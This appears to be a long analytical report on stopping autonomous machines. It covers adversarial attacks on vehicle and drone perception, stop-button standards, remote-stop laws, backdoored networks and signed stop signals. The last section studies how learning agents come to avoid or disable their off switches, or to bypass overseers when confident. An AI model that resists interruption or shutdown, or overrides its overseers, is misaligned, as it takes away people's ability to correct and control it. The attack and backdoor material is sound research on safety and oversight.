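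A certificate is also hard to use on the road. The usual procedure starts from a clean test picture with a known label, but a car may receive a picture that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual check can't certify such a picture if the patch has fooled the underlying classifier. The check requires every masked version to get the same label as the unmasked picture, but covering the patch restores the right label. The defence may still return the right answer, but the car gets no confirmation of it.

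Their own method uses up to four masks at a time and achieved a certified accuracy of 35.1% on patched photographs of everyday objects, where the best earlier method of this type failed completely. It assumes each picture contains at most one patch.

Certified methods exist for detectors too. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, which guarantees that a detector will still find certain objects despite a patch meant to hide them. It lowers ordinary performance by about 1%. In the benchmark's test with one patch, ObjectSeeker scored 69.2, while NutNet, which has no guarantee, scored 87.4. Those scores cover only the attack that the researchers tried, and the certified method is safer against an unknown one.

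### Consistency over time and between cameras

Trackers and sign memory already compare frames over time, which helps explain why so many hiding attacks on cars fail. Other defences look for contradictions directly. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built software that compares two successive frames from three cameras with overlapping views. A real scene should look much the same from neighbouring cameras and shouldn't change abruptly within a twentieth of a second.

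In simulated driving, the software classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in the 1,780 normal samples is still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 0.17%, or two a minute at 20 samples a second. If the car stopped for each one, the defence would disrupt driving more than most attackers would.

The software had also learned from examples of the three attacks it had to detect. Sahu and colleagues tried methods that learn only from normal pictures. These recognised blurred images but couldn't reliably separate the other two attacks from normal driving. The team didn't test the software against attackers who knew about it.

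Two of the three attacks imitated interference with the camera, and the third altered the pictures digitally. None used a printed object. A printed sheet is physically present, so neighbouring cameras both see it and it stays in place from one frame to the next. This kind of check might therefore miss a printed sheet, which is the simplest attack.

### What several sensors can and can't settle

Cross-checking different sensors should catch an error that affects only one of them. If the lidar detects a wall where the camera shows open road, at least one of them is wrong. In late fusion, the software processes each sensor's data separately and then compares the detected objects. In early fusion, it combines the data first and looks for objects in the result.

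Khan and colleagues found that 16 of the 48 studies in their review recommended fusion or a similar defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question. Only seven studies attacked systems that combine sensors, and most of those didn't disturb several sensors in a coordinated way. Just 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. The reviewers conclude that researchers have too readily assumed extra sensors make a car secure.

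Even a perfect second sensor can't detect every fake sign. Lidar can't verify that the word on a roadside plate is genuine, and a car can't ignore a sign just because it's missing from the map, since it has to obey temporary signs.

The software also needs a way to decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree. Suppose a car has two independent sensors, and each misses a real obstacle 1% of the time. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 0.01% of obstacles. If it brakes only when both do, it misses about 2%, or 200 times as many. The first rule is much better at avoiding collisions, but unlike the second, it lets a phantom obstacle in one sensor stop the car. Real systems usually combine sensor readings in more complicated ways, and a bystander can't know how a particular car does it.

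The driving tests by Sahu and colleagues suggest that some systems handle disagreement between sensors badly. The researchers disturbed only the cameras of two simulated cars that also had other sensors. Under continuous blurring, one car's driving score fell from 100 to 0.13. The other car had an additional safety check and its score fell less at most settings, but even without an attack it drove so cautiously that it finished only 74% of its route. The results come from a single route and vary erratically, with some attacks appearing to improve the second car's score. But the attacks caused collisions and made cars run red lights, so they would be a poor emergency control.

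Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack that gave camera and lidar matching evidence of a pedestrian who wasn't there. The software detected the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than for a real car in the scene. They inserted the evidence directly into recorded data, so the result doesn't show that anyone could produce it on a street. They also used a model that their own review lists as lidar-only, so it is unclear how much the camera contributed. They are still right that sensors that agree can all be wrong, but fooling several sensors at once is much harder than holding up a sheet of paper.

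### Publishing a flaw or keeping it secret

Anyone who wants to rely on a flaw has to decide who should know about it.

If researchers publish a weakness, other people can test it on many machines, and the public can learn how to use it. The maker also learns about it and should fix it to protect passengers and other road users from robbers and pranksters who could use the same pattern. The researchers in both the drone and road lidar studies warned companies before publishing. This is good practice in security research, but it would not suit anyone who wanted the weakness to last.

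If people keep the flaw secret, the maker has no particular reason to repair it, but nobody can show that the attack still works on the current software. Showing a failure rate under 10% takes 29 successes in a row for each software version, and the testers would need machines running that version. They could buy a camera drone but not a Waymo taxi, and testing on taxis in service would endanger passengers and reveal the secret.

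Using the flaw would also reveal it. The target machine is covered in cameras, and its maker will want to know why it stopped. After the first well-publicised emergency, the maker's engineers might have a recording of the pattern from several angles. An emergency control that anybody can use would also be hard to keep secret, because millions of people would have to know about it.

A compromise would be to tell only a regulator or a few police officers about the flaw. They could test it in private and perhaps use it a few times. But the regulator would then be knowingly leaving passengers exposed to a danger, and would have to hope that no criminal found the same flaw.

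The maker could also agree to leave the flaw in place. It would then have to preserve the flaw through every update, test it regularly and prevent abuse. The maker would then be maintaining a stop control, so it would do better to design one properly.

### Updates that nobody aimed at the flaw

A weakness can disappear even if the maker never hears of it. Nobody has published a rate for real machines, but suppose, for illustration, that each software update has a 10% chance of removing the weakness. With monthly updates, the chance that it survives a year is 0.9 to the power of 12, or 28%. For a 90% chance of surviving the year, the chance of removal per update would have to be less than 0.9%.

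A person in the street can't see which software version a machine is running, and may not be able to tell from its behaviour. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that predict a car's path. All three were about equally accurate under normal conditions, but attacks affected them to different degrees, with errors of up to about eight metres. The researchers altered data inside the software, not a physical scene, but the result suggests that an update could make an old attack stronger, weaker or useless without changing ordinary driving.

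Pathak and colleagues point out that drones often carry compressed, frozen models that are hard to update. An old pattern might therefore keep working longer against a cheap drone than against a taxi whose maker can update the whole fleet remotely. A malicious owner could also refuse an update and unintentionally keep the flaw. But that owner could just as easily add a filter, and a victim would have no way of knowing about it.

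### Some weakness, and this weakness

The best argument against all this is that the weakness has outlasted more than a decade of attempts to fix it. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can mislead a neural network, and 115 of the 237 papers that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed were mainly about defences. Yet the weakness persists across different designs, and autonomous machines inherit it when their makers build on general-purpose vision models. Even after the adversarial training described above, a detector scored only 60.2 against adversarial clothing. It would be rash to predict that next year's machines will have no such flaws.

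That is a good reason to expect that *some* attack will work on almost any machine, but a particular attack may still fail on a particular machine. If each of 50 patterns has an independent 10% chance of working on a car's current software, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. A security researcher with the car and a few months will almost certainly find a flaw. A bystander with one of the patterns has a 10% chance, and one with time to try five has about a 41% chance.

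The tests on production cars are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues found that most of the older hiding patterns they tried did not work, but a year later Ma and colleagues designed new false signs that usually worked on the two cars they tested.

The best version of the proposal is probably a standing team that searches for new flaws after every update and sends the police fresh patterns to replace those that stop working. This would be expensive, because the team would have to repeat its tests for every model and version. It would also have to decide, for each flaw it found, whether to tell the maker. Criminals would badly want to steal its up-to-date collection of ways to interfere with other people's vehicles.

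Some behaviour survives updates because makers want to keep it. A car that recognises stop signs this year will almost certainly recognise them next year, and its maker will test that it does. A bystander can expect a response to be that reliable only if the maker has promised to preserve it.

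## Stop controls built into the machine

For decades, factories have relied on red buttons that are meant to stop an industrial robot when anyone presses them, whatever the robot's software is doing. The maker has to test that they work. A stop button is the simplest kind of interrupt channel, a path the maker builds in so that a person can halt or override the machine. Driverless cars, farm robots and weapons also have interrupt channels, some of them required by law, but most can be used only by the owner's staff or by officials.

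### From the button to the brakes

A small electric current runs through the stop button for as long as the machine is working. Pressing the button breaks the circuit and stops the machine. A cut wire or a loose plug also breaks the circuit, so the most common faults stop the machine instead of silently disabling the button. Most stop buttons break two separate circuits at once, in case one contact sticks, and then lock in the pressed position.

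Both circuits lead to a safety controller, a relay or small computer that does nothing except monitor such inputs. If either circuit opens, the controller cuts the power to the motors. Springs then close the brakes, which the power had been holding open. The program that plans the robot's movements is not involved, and any commands it still issues have no effect.

After someone presses the emergency stop button, the machine stays stopped until somebody releases the button by hand, and it must not move again until somebody gives a separate command to start. A false stop sign or a printed patch can't keep a machine stopped in this way.

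ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires an emergency stop to be available at all times and to override everything else the machine is doing. It also treats the button as a backup for guards and fences, not as a replacement. The stop's reliability must meet at least SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, or an equivalent grade in another standard.

For machinery, engineers usually express that level as dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 allows up to one in 100,000 hours. To turn this into a chance of failure on demand, suppose that a fault stays hidden until the next test. If faults occur at a rate *λ* and the tests are *T* hours apart, a fault will on average have been there for half the interval, so the chance that the button is already broken when somebody needs it is roughly

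*λT*/2.

The figure is about 4.4% with one test a year (every 8,760 hours) and about 0.4% with one a month. Pressing a button once a month takes a factory only a few minutes.

### Cutting the power or braking first

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping:

| Stop category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once, and the machine coasts or its brakes catch it | Yes |
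| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | No |

Category 2 is excluded because a motor with power can still move if it receives a wrong command. Category 1 often stops a heavy machine sooner than category 0 because the motors help brake, but it depends on the motors and their electronics working. Designers therefore often add a timer that cuts the power after a set delay, whether or not the machine has stopped.

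These categories suit machines that stay put without power, which drones and walking humanoids do not. A drone that hovers on command is in effect doing a category 2 stop. Its closest equivalent to a proper emergency stop is to land and then switch off its rotors, which is a category 1 stop lasting about a minute. ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance.

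ISO also revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025, for the first time since 2011. The standard distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a scanner or light curtain can trigger when someone comes too close. The new edition gives more detail on the reliability of individual safety functions, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work next to people, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety. The standard applies only to industrial robots, so it doesn't cover delivery robots on pavements or helper robots in home kitchens.

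### Keeping the learned software out of the circuit

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), a German catalogue for assessing AI products, points out that fixed rules don't determine how an AI application behaves, which makes it very hard to test completely. A safety controller with ten on-off inputs has 2^10, or 1,024, possible input combinations, which an engineer can check in an afternoon. But there are 2^1,000,000 possible black-and-white pictures of one million pixels, far too many to check.

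Learned software also changes often. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an article on how militaries review new weapons, notes that testing a retrained model can take longer than producing the next one, and that small changes to the training data can change a model's behaviour considerably. If the stop control is separate from the learned software, its tests remain valid after an update. Engineers only need to check that the update has not changed the control, which is much easier than repeating the tests.

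Independence has a large effect on the numbers too. Suppose that a stop control by itself fails one time in a hundred, but that it shares a computer with the driving software, and that 10% of the faults that make the machine dangerous also disable the computer. The chance that the control fails when needed is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

or about 11%, which misses even SIL 1. Making the control itself ten times as reliable would only reduce this to about 10.1%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared computer, so moving the control elsewhere is the only change worth making.

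A written or spoken stop order to a language model relies on the model as well as the computer it runs on, because the order works only if the model follows it. Even the best signal in KillBench stopped fewer than half of the web agents.

A simple controller can stop a delivery robot, but it can't find the hard shoulder of a motorway. To get a car out of traffic, a stop control needs cameras, a map and a planner. These give it more ways to fail, and they are the parts it was supposed to be independent of. Designers can give the car a second, simpler computer with its own sensors for this purpose, or accept that the most independent stop control will stop the car in its lane.

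### When the radio goes silent

Many mobile machines have a wireless stop as well as a button, because people can't always reach a button on a moving vehicle. Safety engineers design the handset to transmit continually a signal that all is well, and the machine stops when the signal ceases. If the handset transmitted only when the user pressed the button, a dead battery or a thick wall could block the stop signal without anybody noticing. A robot that moves at two metres a second and brakes after half a second without a signal travels one metre before it starts to brake.

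The designer has to choose whether a machine stops or continues when it loses radio contact. If it stops, jamming the radio stops the machine instead of disabling the stop control. That is a nuisance for a warehouse robot, and acceptable for a drone if the drone responds by landing. But an army wouldn't want an enemy with a jammer to be able to ground all its drones, and may well program them to continue, which lets the jammer disable the stop control.

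### European rules for driverless machinery

The EU signed a new law on machinery, Regulation 2023/1230, on 14 June 2023 and published it on 29 June, according to European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery* (2023). It is due to replace the old directive on 20 January 2027. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, says the regulation aims partly to deal better with autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless tractors and warehouse trucks. The law doesn't apply to ordinary road vehicles, which have their own rules.

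The law's main new feature is a supervisory function. CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, summarises it as a supervisor who monitors the machine in autonomous mode, receives its alerts, and can stop and restart it. Under the law's annex, a remote supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the working area directly or by camera. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

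That last rule applies the idea of the all-is-well signal to supervision itself, since a stop button is not much help if nobody is watching. It also reflects *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, which defines control to include both monitoring a system and intervening when necessary.

However, the annex requires the function only "where relevant", so people can disagree about which machines need it. The supervisor also works for the machine's owner. Someone standing in the path of a driverless tractor would have to depend on its sensors, the supervisor's attention, or an ordinary emergency stop button, which the annex requires on most machinery.

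### Thirty seconds in California

California's law on driverless cars gives outsiders more power. The law, recorded in AGORA as *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), requires companies that run cars without a person inside to keep an emergency telephone line for officials. A remote employee must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. Each car also needs a voice link that lets an official standing next to it reach such an employee within 30 seconds. If a car has an override system that someone at the scene can use, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it.

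Officials can also clear a whole area by sending the company an emergency geofencing message, which identifies a place that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes, though the cars may take longer to leave. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company whose cars stay in or enter such a zone may have its permit restricted or suspended. The state's motor vehicle department adopted these rules on 28 April 2026, and the law's requirements for emergency access took effect on 1 July.

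Legislators had the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 in mind when they reviewed the rules. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says the mayor ended up personally contacting Waymo's chief executive to get the stalled cars off the streets. A guaranteed answer within 30 seconds would have been much better than relying on the mayor to intervene.

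The system is still slow for an emergency stop. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 400 metres in 30 seconds, and the official then has to explain which car is causing the trouble and why. The system suits a car that is blocking a fire engine, but a driverless van that is pushing a man against a wall has to be stopped much faster.

The law also exempts most driverless lorries over about 4.5 tonnes from the voice link and override access requirements, although their operators must still answer the telephone. It leaves the department to write separate rules for how lorries interact with emergency officials. The law therefore guarantees fewer stop controls for the vehicles that could do the most damage than for taxis.

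### Deactivating a weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires armed systems with autonomous functions to give trained operators "clear procedures" for switching those functions on and off. It also adopts a principle that the military should be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask an operator for new instructions.

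The directive does not require a stop button on every weapon. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. Only a subset, which it calls operator-supervised, must let an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Other autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover unarmed drones and vehicles.

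Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks and objected that it never defines the "appropriate" level of human judgment it requires. Defenders could reply that a single definition would hardly fit both a ship's missile defences, which have seconds to react, and a drone that circles for hours. That is a reasonable argument against one rule for how much humans must decide, but a much weaker argument against requiring a way to stop the weapon.

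The directive also requires the armed services to build AI that withstands adversarial attacks and spoofing, including printed patterns meant to stop a weapon, and to retest changed systems to make sure their critical safety features have not got worse. If the services succeed, the flaws that such patterns exploit will disappear and the designed controls will remain. That suits a military, because its enemies could use the same flaws to stop its weapons.

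The rules may soon change. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) described an update to the directive as pending in July, and Wood and Hamilton still described its review process as current in late September. A bill from the U.S. Senate (2026) would legally require that operators be able to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems whose behaviour is unintended or illegal. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a framework that would require ways to intervene and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The panel's approval doesn't make the framework law, but a statute would be harder to drop than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

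### A flaw, a planted response and a signed order

All these rules give control to people the maker or owner already knows about. A bystander or a police officer from another town would need a signal that can stop any machine from outside. There are three ways to get one. People could exploit an accidental flaw, as in the attacks on cameras and lidar. The maker could secretly plant a response to a particular image or event. Or makers could agree on a public stop signal that only authorised people can send.

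Researchers have mostly studied planted responses, which they call backdoors, as a form of sabotage. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a sign-reading network that worked normally on ordinary signs but misread a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign more than 90% of the time. The response partly survived retraining on another country's signs. A planted response can be much more dependable than an accidental flaw because someone has deliberately trained the network to produce it.

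Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) put the technique to honest use in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. They planted odd responses in networks so that the owners could later prove that a copy was theirs. A maker could plant a "stop" response in the same way, but once people had seen the trigger used, anybody could copy it, as with a printed sheet.

Cryptography could limit who can trigger a stop control. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how someone could plant a response that only the holder of a secret key can trigger, and that nobody else can find by testing the network. They meant this as a warning. Owners and regulators can't inspect a stop control they can't detect, and the same method would hide a command to act just as well.

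Code planted in vehicles to stop them has already caused one public dispute. In 2023, the Polish hacking group Dragon Sector reported finding code that immobilised passenger trains after they had stood in the workshops of repair companies that competed with the manufacturer, Newag. The operators had not known why the trains wouldn't start. Newag denied responsibility.

An open signal would use the same cryptography without the secrecy. The authority that issues the order keeps a private key, a long secret number, and uses it to compute a signature *s* from a message *m*:

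*s* = Sign(private key, *m*).

Every machine carries the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The machine accepts an order only if Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) succeeds. The message *m* names an action, the one machine it applies to, and a time, so that nobody can record an order and replay it the next day. The makers can publish everything except the private key, so the control doesn't depend on keeping a weakness secret.

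Parts of such a system exist. IEEE 1609.2, a standard for radio messages between vehicles, specifies how to sign them, but it doesn't require a car to stop for anyone. General Motors has offered a remote slowdown for stolen cars through its OnStar service since 2009. The owner reports the theft, the police confirm that they can see the car and that conditions are safe, and an operator then reduces the engine's power while the steering and brakes keep working. The service is authenticated but not open, since it works only on one company's cars and through its own staff. In 2014, the civil liberties group Statewatch published plans from a European network of police technology experts that proposed work on remotely stopping cars of every make.

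Poland's railways use an emergency radio signal that is open but not authenticated. Any train that receives it brakes automatically, which works well when a driver sees an obstacle on the line. In August 2023, people with radio transmitters used the signal to halt about 20 trains in the north-west of the country. Nobody was hurt. The signal stopped every train in range, as it was designed to, even though the people sending it had no authority to do so.

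Judged by the five premises, the three approaches compare as follows:

| Premise | Accidental flaw | Planted response | Open, signed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes what the machine does | Sometimes | Yes, if the maker tests it | Yes, if it reaches a separate controller |
| Works on unfamiliar machines | Unpredictable | Only on that maker's machines | Yes, if every maker adopts it |
| Leads to a safe state | By luck | By design | By design |
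| Stops only the right machine | Depends on aim and position | Poor, unless a key is involved | Good, because the order names the machine |
| Lasts after the maker knows | Unlikely | As long as the maker wishes | As long as the law requires |

Nobody has shown in practice that a signed signal would meet the many conditions in the right-hand column across different makes of car, and its success would depend more on regulators than on cryptography. But engineers could specify and test it, and when it failed, they could find out why.

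### Out of reach, jammed or removed

Built-in controls have weaknesses too. If a stop signal must be addressed to a specific machine, a person who can't identify the machine can't use it, for instance because a thief has removed a delivery robot's number plate. Someone outside a locked car can't reach a button on its dashboard. A remote stop needs a working network, and a blackout that strands a fleet of taxis may also cut power to the mobile phone masts.

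Owners can remove a control too, since anyone who has a machine for long enough can probably disconnect its radio or replace its software. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had stolen farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. After moving it more than 1,000 kilometres, the thieves found that somebody had locked it remotely. They then seemed to be looking for experts who could bypass the lock, CNN reported.

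Manufacturers can make the stop receiver harder to disable, for example by having the safety controller power the motors only when the receiver is working. A determined army or criminal gang would still manage to disable it, or would build machines without a stop control. Built-in stops are therefore useful mainly in accidents, against thieves who don't have time to disable them, and on machines whose owners obey the law.

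### Whoever holds the key

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses underground, where outside signals couldn't interfere. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was an older bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power control system over the mobile network, for software updates and diagnostics. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

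Ruter found no sign that Yutong had ever misused this access, and Yutong said it followed the law and used the data for maintenance. Yutong may not have built a stop control, but any maker that can replace a vehicle's software over the air can probably also immobilise the vehicle, whatever country the maker is based in. Most makers of driverless cars can update their software this way.

The buses were easy to isolate because all the remote traffic ran through a few points, and Ruter planned to screen incoming updates before they reached a bus. These measures are sensible for a city worried about a foreign company, but a malicious owner would take the same ones to escape a police order. Engineers can't make a link easy for the city to cut and hard for a malicious owner to cut unless they decide in advance whose orders should count.

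California has made such a decision without much discussion of this risk. The state requires remote assistants to be able to immobilise cars. According to the Assembly's paper, they may work outside the United States because California accepts a foreign driving licence. A call centre abroad could then have a stop control for all of a company's taxis in San Francisco.

Individuals as well as foreign states can misuse stop controls. In 2010, a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's account to disable more than 100 customers' cars. The dealership had fitted the cars with devices that stopped them from starting if buyers missed payments. Customers were stranded, and some cars' horns wouldn't stop, until the dealership changed its passwords.

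A public stop signal would have many more keyholders. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies. If each had its own key and only a one-in-10,000 chance per year of losing it or having a corrupt officer misuse it, the chance of at least one such incident in a year would be

1 − 0.9999^18,000,

or about 83%. So the designers would have to assume that keys will leak and limit what a stolen one can do. A key could work only within a few hundred metres of its holder and expire each day, and the system could refuse to stop more than a handful of machines at once without a second authority's agreement. Each restriction would make misuse harder but also give an honest officer one more way to fail in an emergency.

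The strongest argument against an open stop signal is that someone with a master key could strand the whole fleet, while an adversarial pattern that works on one car model in four can strand only some taxis. But companies already hold such keys to their own fleets, so refusing to build a public signal would leave that danger in place. It makes more sense to regulate the existing keys first, and to add a public one only with tight limits on its range and the number of machines it can stop.

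### Who may stop somebody else's machine

Any worker on a factory floor may press the emergency stop, but on the street the right to stop a machine belongs mainly to its owner and the state. California's law lists police officers, first responders and emergency dispatchers among the officials who may use its emergency line to the company. Bystanders are not on the list, but they can call the ordinary emergency number and ask the dispatcher to contact the company.

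Someone who acts without permission may break laws such as those against damaging property or obstructing traffic. Radio jammers are illegal for American civilians, and local police generally can't use them either. US federal law counts drones as aircraft and makes it a serious crime to damage one. Only a few federal departments had clear authority to disable a drone in flight until a law of December 2025 extended it to trained state and local police in certain situations, but not to private citizens. The stalker's victim can presumably open a printed umbrella legally, but knocking the drone out of the air could be a federal crime.

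Many legal systems excuse a person who breaks a law to prevent something worse. American federal courts that recognise this defence of necessity usually ask whether the person chose the lesser evil, whether the harm was imminent, whether they could reasonably expect their action to prevent it, and whether they had any legal alternative. A pedestrian who stops a van that is crushing a man would probably meet all four tests. The San Francisco protesters with their traffic cones would have found it much harder to meet them, because nobody was in immediate danger from the cars they chose.

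The last two questions bear directly on adversarial attacks. Someone who uses a pattern that hardly ever works has little reason to expect it to prevent the harm. Once the law guarantees an official way to stop the machine within 30 seconds, a court may ask why the person didn't use that instead.

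## Whether a learning machine leaves its stop control alone

A stop button works only while somebody can reach it. A factory robot that repeats the same movements all day will never interfere with its button, but a robot that learns from experience may learn to avoid the places where people press it. This can happen even if the robot has no information about what the button is for, as long as being stopped lowers its score.

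### A robot that avoids a doorway

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most. Suppose an office robot earns 10 points for each parcel it delivers through a certain doorway. A longer route earns only 8 because it takes more time. People often stand near the doorway, so a guard halts the robot there on 30% of its trips, and a halted trip earns nothing. The doorway route is then worth, on average,

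0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points.

The longer route is worth more, so the robot eventually takes it every time, and the guard at the doorway can no longer stop it. The same would happen at any halt rate above 20%. The guard had good reasons for each halt and the designers chose a sensible reward, but the program treats the halts as a drawback of the doorway, like a slippery floor.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a worse case, in which a simulated robot can switch off its stop control. The robot loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal beyond a narrow corridor. In the corridor, it has a 50% chance of an interruption that holds it in place until the run ends after 100 steps, for a score of −100. A button disables the interruption. Pressing it takes only a few extra steps, so the robot that scores highest on average always presses it.

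Compensating the robot for each halt can cause the opposite problem. If the compensation is too generous, the robot learns to get itself halted.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong worked out which learning programs would not pick up this habit. They call a program safely interruptible if, however often people have stopped it, it ends up acting as though nobody will stop it again. If the office robot were safely interruptible, it would keep using the doorway, where the guard can reach it.

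Whether a program qualifies depends on how it values an action that leads to further choices. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in one term. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, they are:

Q-learning: value of an action = reward now + value of the *best* next action

Sarsa: value of an action = reward now + value of the next action *actually taken*

At the doorway, the robot can go through, worth 10, or stand still, worth 0. The guard forces it to stand still 30% of the time. Q-learning values the approach to the doorway at 10 because it counts the best next action, going through, even when the guard prevents it. Sarsa averages what actually happened and gets 7. A robot using Q-learning therefore keeps using the doorway, while one using Sarsa takes the long way round. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa with a small change. After a halt, the program updates its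 values with an action it would have chosen itself, not the one people forced on it.

The calculation works only if the robot records the halt as an action, "stand still". If a relay cuts the power while the program is commanding "go through", and the robot records that command followed by no reward, Q-learning will also lower the doorway's value to 7. A maker who fits a power cut to a learning robot would have to log each halt as "stand still".

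The proof also makes strong assumptions. The robot's world must have a finite number of situations, and the robot must be able to get from any of them to any other, which isn't true of a robot that can fall down the stairs. It must also keep trying every action in every situation. Halts that always succeed could prevent this, so the robot has to ignore some of them at first. In one of the paper's schedules, the chance that a halt takes effect after *t* steps is

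1 − *c*/log *t*,

where *c* is a constant of at most 1. With *c* = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of halts after a million steps. This deliberate disobedience would use up most of the failures that the lowest safety integrity level allows. A smaller *c* reduces it, but the robot then explores less in the places where people stop it.

A robot that has finished learning doesn't need such a schedule. Its maker could train it before sale and then freeze its program, so it learns nothing from later halts. The problem would return if the maker retrained the program on records from everyday use, because those records include the halts.

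Orseau and Armstrong left open whether their approach extends to methods that search directly for the behaviour with the highest total reward. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt showed that such methods do create an incentive to avoid interruptions. A robot trained this way may stay away from its supervisors or change its behaviour so that they don't intervene. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a learning program found adversarial examples that defeated a filter meant to block its dangerous actions. The filter was also a learned program, which is another reason to keep learned programs out of a stop control.

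Langlois and Everitt point out that a program which ignores every change to its actions, including interruptions, will also ignore damage that it does to itself. If a robot's arm works less well after each heavy lift, such a program won't learn to lift less.

### A machine that gains by asking

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design in which the machine does better by leaving its off switch alone. The machine's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

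Imagine a gardening robot that could cut back a hedge. It calculates a 70% chance that the owner would value the result at +10 and a 30% chance that the owner would hate it, at −15. Switching off is worth 0. Cutting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.

If the robot waits and the owner always decides correctly, the robot cuts the hedge only when the owner wants it cut. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the robot gains 4.5 by letting the owner decide, all of it from the mistakes the owner prevents.

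The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can turn into a loss if the owner sometimes gives the wrong answer:

| Chance, by the robot's estimate, that the owner wants the hedge cut | Cut at once | Wait for an owner who is always right | Wait for an owner who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 5.85 |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is 70% confident does better to wait for its owner unless the owner is wrong more than about 39% of the time. At 99% confidence, the limit falls to 1.5%. HSE assumes an error rate of one in ten for plant operators, so a robot this confident would calculate that it does better to bypass someone with that error rate.

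Sometimes the machine should bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach. But the same reasoning would lead a machine that is confident and wrong to bypass people when they most need the switch.

(The flat 10% error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors.)

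Designers can't solve this by making every machine very unsure, because the machines would then ask too often and get less done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the machine can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the switch. A machine with other ways to find out might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

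### When the machine's goal is wrong

The off-switch result assumes that the programmers have described the possible goals correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if they haven't. In its example, the machine has a 10% chance of containing a simple mistake, a plus sign where there should be a minus. A machine with the mistake is still uncertain about the person's wishes, but every possibility it considers is wrong, and under each one it does better by ignoring an order to shut down. Disobeying loses 50 points in half of these cases, which is a 5% chance overall and an average loss of 2.5 points. The machine can earn at most 2 points, so people would be better off without it.

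Carey then changed the example so that a shutdown order takes effect whatever the machine has calculated. The average result rose to +0.9. When the machine could avoid the place where the order applied by taking another route, the average became negative again. Carey concludes that the theorems behind the off-switch game are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

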